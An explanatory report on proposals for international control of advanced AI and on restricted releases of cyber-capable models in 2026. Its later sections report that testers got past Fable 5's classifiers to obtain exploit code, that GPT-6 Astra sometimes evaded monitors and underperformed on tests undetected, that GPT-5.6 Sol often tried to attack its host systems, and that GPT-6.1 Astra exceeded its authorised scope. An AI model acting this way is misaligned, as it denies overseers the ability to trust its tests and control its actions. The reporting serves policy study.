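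The consultants did not believe a ban on bombs would work, even with inspections. A country needs much the same mines and plants for atomic power as for atomic bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what the people running them intended. The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants itself. Countries could still do safe work, such as using radioactive materials in hospitals. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would not need to ask what it was for, because any such plant would break the rules.

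The Authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have theirs and would have some time to respond before it could build many bombs. The report did not say how to punish a government that broke the agreement.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, which Baruch did on 14 June 1946 after making changes to it. He demanded that violators be punished without fail and that no country be able to veto the punishment. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto decisions in the UN Security Council. Without that right, the Soviet Union could expect the United States and its friends to outvote it. Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was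 working. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had also let American production continue at first, but left open when it would end.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to let foreigners survey its uranium while only the United States had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

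During the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet scientists had started their first nuclear reactor five days before the vote. By 1948 the talks were deadlocked.

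Historians disagree about whether either government really wanted an agreement. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not give up its weapon until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Some historians conclude that American officials wanted to keep their monopoly, or wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame for refusing. But Acheson and Lilienthal had worked hard on a plan that would have ended the monopoly, and Lilienthal was dismayed when Truman chose Baruch. Stalin had ordered an all-out atomic programme in August 1945, before any plan existed. The historian David Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. If so, the consultants' original plan would probably have failed too.

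Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this history for lessons about later technologies. They found that radical plans for dealing with a dangerous technology can win broad support, but that the support may be weak or cynical. They found that policymakers improvised more than they followed a grand strategy, and thought secrecy might have done harm. Groves, for example, greatly overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb, and few people knew enough to correct him. Zaidi and Dafoe think technical experts can have great influence if they are also good at politics. The consultants wrote the first draft but had little say once Baruch took over.

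### A joint project with an American majority

William MacAskill's plan for AI assumes that the United States would refuse to give up control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes his draft treaty for an organisation called Intelsat for AGI, which would have a near-monopoly on building AGI and would hire one or more companies to do the work. MacAskill tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable, but he expects many of the details to be wrong.

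Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, would be included because they are important to chip-making. Other countries, including China, could join later, and Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10^27 calculations, and they would have to let the project check that the model couldn't automate much AI research.

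Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights or changing the treaty would require two-thirds of the votes, 14.7 percentage points more than the United States would have. To close that gap, it would need the support of all eight other founders, or votes from later members to make up the difference.

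This protects the other countries less than it seems to, because companies' shares would carry no votes. Suppose companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and the project counted only voting shares. The American 52 points would then be exactly two-thirds of the remaining 78, and the United States could make every major decision by itself, including changes to the treaty. MacAskill's summary includes a requirement that would prevent this: two-thirds of the founding members, six of the nine, must also agree. The draft treaty omits that requirement, even though it would protect the smaller founders better than any adjustment to the percentages.

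The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founding member a part of them. Half of its computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down. MacAskill suspects the United States might not accept this, so he also suggests letting each country disable only the computers it owns. Dividing the weights makes a stored copy harder to steal, but the project would still have to combine them to run the model. If the American government seized a data centre in the United States, the other founders would depend on the off switches, which would have to work even with soldiers guarding the building.

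The treaty would also require two-thirds of the votes to limit how the AI may behave, for example by forbidding loyalty to a single country or person. This would make it harder for one leader to give the AI a hidden loyalty, provided the founders could inspect the AI's training as well as its written rules.

Members would share the profits in proportion to their investment and could buy the best chips. Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they trained no models above the limit without permission and did not attack members. Those in good standing would receive some of the profits, paid access to models the project had opened, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The others would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill wants outsiders to gain enough that they have less reason to race or steal the weights. But outsiders could not enforce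 the promise once the project had superintelligence.

MacAskill thinks the United States might agree to his proposal for a joint project because it would get money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China. According to Forethought, such threats are more plausible, and a joint project more likely, if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion. MacAskill thinks they probably won't expect one. He has also become more hesitant about the project since he wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks that a software explosion may be smaller and that companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

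### Why he chose Intelsat

Intelsat was an international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. In July 1961 President Kennedy invited other countries to join such a network. The United States had most of the technology, but an international telephone call also needs a ground station and a telephone company at the other end. Eleven countries signed an interim agreement in August 1964, and Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965.

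Each member's votes depended on its investment. An American company, Comsat, started with 61 percent and also managed the network. Important decisions needed a share of the votes at least 12.5 percentage points larger than Comsat's. Comsat could therefore block any important decision but couldn't pass one without help, mainly from western Europe, which had about 30 percent. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and limited each member to 40 percent of the votes.

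MacAskill likes this model because the other countries had real influence but couldn't obstruct the daily work. Forethought argues that an AGI project could get most of the benefits of international control by giving other countries influence over relatively few decisions and letting the United States make the rest. An interim agreement also lets the work start before everyone settles the permanent terms.

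Intelsat's members lost little by waiting until 1973 for better terms, because the United States still needed their ground stations and their customers. An AGI project might not need its junior partners for that long. MacAskill's draft calls for a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. In a one-year takeoff, the United States could have superintelligence four years before it had to renegotiate. The other founders should therefore assume that the interim terms are the only ones they will get.

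The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could coexist without much danger, but countries with rival AGI projects would have far more reason to fear each other. An AGI project that failed to attract China would therefore not end the race.

### An allied partnership and a CERN for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. The allies would include Britain, European Union countries, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the companies would include Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. Belfield would exclude China because he thinks the risk of espionage and the military value of AI make a joint US-China project neither feasible nor desirable.

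His main model is the F-35, a fighter aircraft that the United States developed with several allies. The allies joined in three tiers, and those that contributed more got more of the technology, more chances to win contracts and earlier delivery. Applied to AI, this model would settle who pays and who gets to use the results first, but it would not determine how votes are divided.

The partners would train their largest models at one secure site, so the weights would initially be stored there. Elsewhere in his paper, Belfield describes chips that begin a large training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic key. If the partnership used such chips, each member could veto new training but would not necessarily hold a copy of the finished model. Outsiders could still buy advanced chips if an international agency certified that they regulated AI properly.

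Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and part of his case has since weakened. He expected the largest computing clusters to become too expensive for almost any company, but the big American technology companies' investment plans for 2026 suggest that several can still afford them. The allies' strongest contribution is now the supply of chips and chip-making machines. They could threaten to put these into a project without the United States, though Belfield doubts that Japan or South Korea would risk losing American military protection.

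People often call such proposals a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded near Geneva. Physicists needed accelerators that small countries could not afford alone, and AI developers now need similarly expensive computers. But the phrase covers several ideas, including a general AI laboratory, one for socially useful AI and one for safety research. The European Commission used the comparison for RAISE, a pilot programme it began in November 2025 to help scientists use AI in their research. RAISE does not try to build AGI.

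If an AGI laboratory copied CERN's rules, each member state would have one vote, however much it paid. The laboratory would hold the weights, do no military work and have to publish its results, so outsiders could use nearly everything. These rules would suit safety research, which is more useful if every developer can read it, but applying them to the weights of a system that could design weapons would be dangerous. The United States would also be unlikely to accept the same vote as a country with no AI industry. A laboratory that built AGI would therefore need much more secrecy than CERN, and probably weighted votes, which would make it more like MacAskill's project.

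### An agreement to stop

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that nobody should build superintelligence yet, because nobody knows how to align it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other powerful states could join the council later, and the coalition would try to include as many countries as possible.

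The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 calculations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that amount. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would not. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies. People could still use existing models on the monitored chips.

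The coalition would also have to restrict research, because better software lets developers do more with the same number of calculations. At the recent pace that Davidson and Houlden assume, software alone makes training about ten times as efficient every two years. Two years after the agreement, a run at the legal limit could then produce a model about as good as one that takes 10^25 calculations today. But research is much harder to check than hardware, because a better algorithm can fit on a few pages, while a large data centre needs an enormous power supply.

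The council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, so neither could outvote the other. China would not have to give up a veto, as the Soviet Union refused to do in 1946, but the council could hardly punish either country for cheating. Scher and colleagues therefore want each country to gather its own evidence as well as rely on inspectors. A government that found cheating could leave the agreement and resume its own programme, and that threat might be enough to deter a rival that feared a race.

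They concede that the halt would give up useful AI and the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is worse. Someone who thought alignment was nearly solved would reasonably reject the halt, since a delay of decades would postpone new medicines and other benefits.

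A halt would be simpler than a joint project in that its members would not have to share weights or profits, but China would have to take part from the beginning. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without stopping anyone else, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

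### How long it takes to build an institution

The table shows the number of months from a public proposal or the first formal talks to when an agreement took effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants, the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in France.

| Institution or treaty | Proposal or first talks | Took effect | Months |
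|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | August 1944 | October 1945 | 14 |
| Intelsat's interim agreement | July 1961 | August 1964 | 37 |
| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | 43 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | March 1970 | 55 |
| CERN | December 1949 | September 1954 | 57 |
| ITER | November 1985 | October 2007 | 263 |

If governments had waited for the takeoff to begin, all of these would have come too late in a one-year takeoff. Even the United Nations, which was founded near the end of a world war, would have been two months late. In a ten-year takeoff, everything except ITER would have been ready in time. An AGI project that took as long as Intelsat would still have almost seven years to work and correct its mistakes.

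An international project can also take years to produce results after the agreement takes effect. CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, three years after its founding treaty came into force. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 in 2001, but the first American squadron was not ready for combat until 2015. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades. A joint AI project could go faster by hiring existing companies and using existing data centres, as MacAskill proposes, but nine governments would still have to agree on funding and security rules.

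Governments can act faster when they agree on something narrow. On 15 July 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Moscow on a partial nuclear test ban. They finished within ten days, and the treaty took effect in October. But they had been negotiating over tests since 1958, so they already knew each other's positions. They also didn't need a new inspection body, because each could detect explosions in the atmosphere with its own instruments. No country can yet detect a forbidden AI training run as easily from abroad.

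A narrow first agreement could give a larger one time to develop. Suppose a takeoff would otherwise last one year, and negotiations for a joint project began on the first day and took as long as Intelsat's. For the project to begin before the takeoff ended, a temporary limit on training and research would have to extend the takeoff by at least 25 months. The limit would also have to start early, while a few more months could still make a difference. This is another reason to draft both agreements in advance, as Forethought recommends for a joint project.

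### The American and Chinese dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed only to hold talks on AI and to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

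Such a channel can be quick to build. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and had it working ten weeks later. Deciding what to report is harder. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into another country's computers could trigger a warning. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can't pass on warnings it never receives. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. The channel doesn't commit either government to slowing AI down.

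The governments describe their talks differently. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman still called the talks an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as saying the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, while Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of it.

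The American and Chinese governments disagree about how new their dialogue on AI is. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a new dialogue that the leaders' next meeting would advance. But China's commerce ministry had announced on 24 September that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That dialogue was the first within the trade talks, but American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

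Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always stay under human control. Trump announced the next day that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or timetable. The announcement was still a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any new guardrails.

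Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is much broader, but neither government has said what counts as a major operation or how the other could check compliance.

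The White House had promised an exchange by November, separate from the Shenzhen summit. The US and Chinese governments scheduled it for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead.

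## Who got access to the most capable models in 2026, and who decided

While governments were still discussing how to share control of AI, a few American companies were already choosing who could use their best systems. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) called this choice the deployment problem. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, imagined a developer close to building a very powerful and possibly dangerous system. The developer may cause a catastrophe if it rushes, but if it waits, somebody less careful may build and release something similar. Making its own system safe doesn't solve the problem, because others are still catching up.

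One option is to give the system first to people who can use it to protect everyone else, for example by fixing security flaws before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Model | First users | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of Anthropic's security partners | Anthropic, then the US Commerce Department |
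| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, until 12 June | The US Commerce Department |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations | OpenAI, at the US government's request |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Vetted organisations, then paying customers | OpenAI |
| October (planned) | GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release | OpenAI |

### Anthropic chooses its partners

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in widely used video software, had gone undetected for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.

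Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Claude Mythos Preview, began with eleven outside partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Maintainers of such software could apply for access. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, told customers in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that their account team would contact them if they were on the list for access.

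Anthropic had discussed the model with American officials, but it ran the programme and chose whom to invite. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools. The roughly 200 organisations that had them were a tiny fraction of that number.

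Outsiders could check little of the evidence for the restriction. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in June that Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details. His second objection is stronger. Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. But Anthropic could not publish most of the flaws without helping attackers, so the public had to rely on the company and a few testers.

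OpenAI soon did much the same, announcing on 30 April that it would give its GPT-5.5 Cyber tool only to approved defenders, who had to submit their credentials and explain their plans. AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticised Anthropic for this approach.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block anything slightly suspicious, even though this meant blocking many harmless requests.

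At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version, wherever they were. The Commerce Department had used its export control powers, which normally apply to goods and technical information going abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

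The government acted because researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company later gave other models the same tasks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

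If that is right, the suspension did not keep the demonstrated ability away from anyone. But officials had reason to worry about more than that one exploit, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, and a failure of the safeguards might have exposed the abilities that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous to release. Whether one exploit suggests a broader weakness in the safeguards is a technical question. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a method that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities and had not found one, and the government did not publish an answer.

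The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter described by Fortune (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing's foreign members still had to wait for Mythos 5, although Anthropic had wanted to include them.

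Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked ordinary programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about failed safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. DW reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

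The Commerce Department issued the order three days after the release, which is extremely fast for a government. The hypothetical government in the earlier example took 24 months. The department could act this quickly because it already had the legal power and did not have to publish its evidence or hear Anthropic's side first. As a result, most of the argument over whether the order was justified came after hundreds of millions of people had lost access. Christopher Padilla, who supervised export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but told CyberScoop that the policymaking had been ad hoc.

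### Approval without a licence

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials intervened before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected a gradual release but had not expected to need government approval for each customer.

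The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that companies decided for themselves when to release a model and needed no permission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the official cited an executive order of 2 June, in which Trump ruled out compulsory licences for AI models. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the order instead set up voluntary early access for the government, lasting up to 30 days.

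The official's account may be legally correct, but it leaves out the pressure on the companies. Two weeks before GPT-5.6's limited release, the Commerce Department had effectively taken a rival's product off the market in an afternoon. Any company in OpenAI's position would have had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. OpenAI had started working with the administration before the Fable suspension, so fear of the same treatment does not explain all of its cooperation. But OpenAI said when it announced the limited preview that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

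The arrangement also made it hard to hold anyone responsible. A security company that failed to get into the group of 20 could not challenge a licensing decision, because officially there was none. OpenAI and the government could each blame the other for the limit.

### GPT-6 Astra and the version that OpenAI shelved

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

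Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it made another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that second test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes an attack Astra built against a well-protected browser. The attack took over the computer when the browser opened a file.

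Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a dangerous model needs, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened those safeguards, then concluded that they reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model.

On 3 September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for approved cyber defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying customers were to follow within days. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that some of those waiting complained and that Altman apologised.

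The lasting limit was on what Astra's public version would do. In tests where people tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it later to Blue, Daybreak's basic tier. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that a monitoring system could also halt legitimate work unrelated to security.

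Members of an access programme do not always get much more than the public does. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 responded to 1.5 percent of requests for advanced cyber work, and the version for Blue members to 2 percent. A specialised version for members of Red, a more selective tier, responded to 95 percent.

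OpenAI's evidence that Astra would behave safely was mixed. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing the task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers told the model to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. These results are troubling because OpenAI relies on tests and monitoring to decide whether a model is safe to release.

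OpenAI had planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had dropped the plan. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised Astra for improving in this respect, so a good result for one version was poor evidence about the next.

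Shelving a release was costly for a company competing for customers, so the decision suggests that internal tests can change what a company does. But it only limits what the public can use, not what the model does inside the company.

### The Defense Department wants fewer limits

The Commerce Department thought Anthropic's safeguards were too weak, although earlier in the year the Defense Department had objected that the company's limits on military use were too strict. Anthropic did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

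He threatened to make Anthropic provide its models without those limits by using the Defense Production Act, the law the President uses in *AI 2027* to take over rival companies' computers. He also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the company's AI was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger.

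Amodei refused to drop the limits. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. The government did not carry out its other threat. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the label, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic illegally for its public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version while it considered the case. The department could therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but other agencies could use the company's models. Neither ruling settled whether the label was lawful. On 3 September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos,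 according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

A defender of the department could reasonably say that elected governments, not company executives, should decide how an army fights. Anthropic's limits gave the company a say in military policy that no voter had approved. But the government's ordinary remedy was to buy from another supplier, which it quickly did. The label went further by punishing Anthropic for its terms of sale.

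The dispute also matters for the risk of AI-enabled coups, because a supplier's contractual ban on mass surveillance is one of the few limits that a president cannot remove by order. The ban is a weak protection if another company will supply the same thing without it, and weaker still if a company can lose its government business for insisting on it.

### What four to seven months can repair

Restricted release gives defenders a head start that lasts until attackers can get a similar model without safeguards. The most likely source is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards and its developer cannot take it back. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were about four months behind the most capable models on average in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that two leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind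 on cyber tasks.

A lag of four to seven months from the launch of Mythos Preview would end between early August and early November. These dates are estimates, since the lag varies from model to model. Closed rivals can arrive sooner. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, but GPT-5.6, which officials already considered similar, reached its first users 80 days after Mythos Preview did. GPT-5.6's safeguards made it less useful to attackers than an open model would have been.

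According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. The software industry usually waits about another 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch, which brings the total to about 59 days. A four-month head start over attackers would therefore leave time to complete this process for flaws reported in the first two months, and a seven-month head start for those reported in the first five.

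The problem is the number of flaws. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model found 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62 percent were real and serious. At that rate, almost 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real and serious. By 22 May, 45 days after the launch, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

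If all 75 patches came during those 45 days, maintainers were fixing 50 a month. The table shows how many of the 3,900 they would fix at that pace and at ten times that pace.

| Pace of repair | After four months | After seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a month | 200 | 350 |
| 500 a month | 2,000 | 3,500 |

The slower pace is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic expected many more patches soon and thought it had missed some that maintainers had made without announcing them. But even the faster pace would leave hundreds of serious flaws unpatched after seven months. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

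Companies that fix their own software did much better. They had paid staff and could change their code without waiting for anyone. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using one of Anthropic's publicly available models patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though not all were serious.

A patch also protects only those who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what the developer fixed, much as Soviet readers compared two printings of the Smyth report. Releasing a patch may therefore increase the danger for a while to organisations that are slow to install it, such as hospitals that have to test every change to their equipment first.

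Better models also keep adding to the list, so some programs that one model has checked will need checking again with the next. By late November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, its third update since Mythos 5's predecessor came out in April. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.6 percent on a test of rediscovering known flaws, up from 78.3 percent for the previous version.

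A head start of four to seven months is much more valuable to a large software company than to a volunteer project or a water supplier. Giving more defenders access to the model would help them find flaws, but finding flaws no longer holds them back. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in free use of its model as it donated to open-source security groups. Some of that use could go towards writing patches, and the company said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Paying more people to check and install patches would probably protect more systems than adding another hundred partners.

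### Whether companies should be the gatekeepers

In April 2026, Anthropic was in the best position to decide who got access to its Mythos model. It knew what the model could do and could contact the makers of the most important software within days, and Congress had passed no law on who should have access to such systems. An immediate public release would have given the model to attackers before defenders had used it. Keeping it entirely private would have left software flaws in place for the next developer's customers to find.

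Forethought's report on coups also favours giving defenders hacking abilities first, but under supervision. Anthropic supervised its own programme and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over, but did not commit to a date.

The first argument against letting private companies control access is that they have a commercial interest in who gets it. Several of the organisations that got Mythos Preview first are among the largest in the world, and some sell Anthropic's models to their own customers. JPMorganChase could secure its systems before smaller banks. Anthropic may have chosen these organisations purely because so many people depend on their software, but a company that wanted to reward its business partners could have chosen much the same ones.

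Restricted access also leaves the company that controls it with dangerous knowledge. In May Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to the software's maintainers. The backlog arose because Anthropic checked each report carefully, and there is no sign that it misused any of the flaws. But a less scrupulous company, or a spy inside a careful one, could do enormous damage with such a list. A government that took over the company would also get the list.

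OpenAI argues for wider access in its cybersecurity plan, which proposes "democratizing" defensive tools among trusted people and organisations throughout society. This would reduce the advantage of a few large companies, but OpenAI would still decide whom to trust. Anthropic also widened access on 6 October, when it let security teams apply to a programme with three levels of access. Accepting applications is fairer than inviting users, provided the company publishes its criteria and applies them to its competitors and critics too.

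Favouritism would still be a danger if the government decided who got access. The suspension of Fable 5 might have been an honest mistake or a sensible precaution, but it affected a company that the Defense Department was already punishing. Without published evidence, outsiders could not tell whether the reasons were security or politics. Officials who can choose a model's customers one by one can also exclude a newspaper, an opposition party or a foreign ally.

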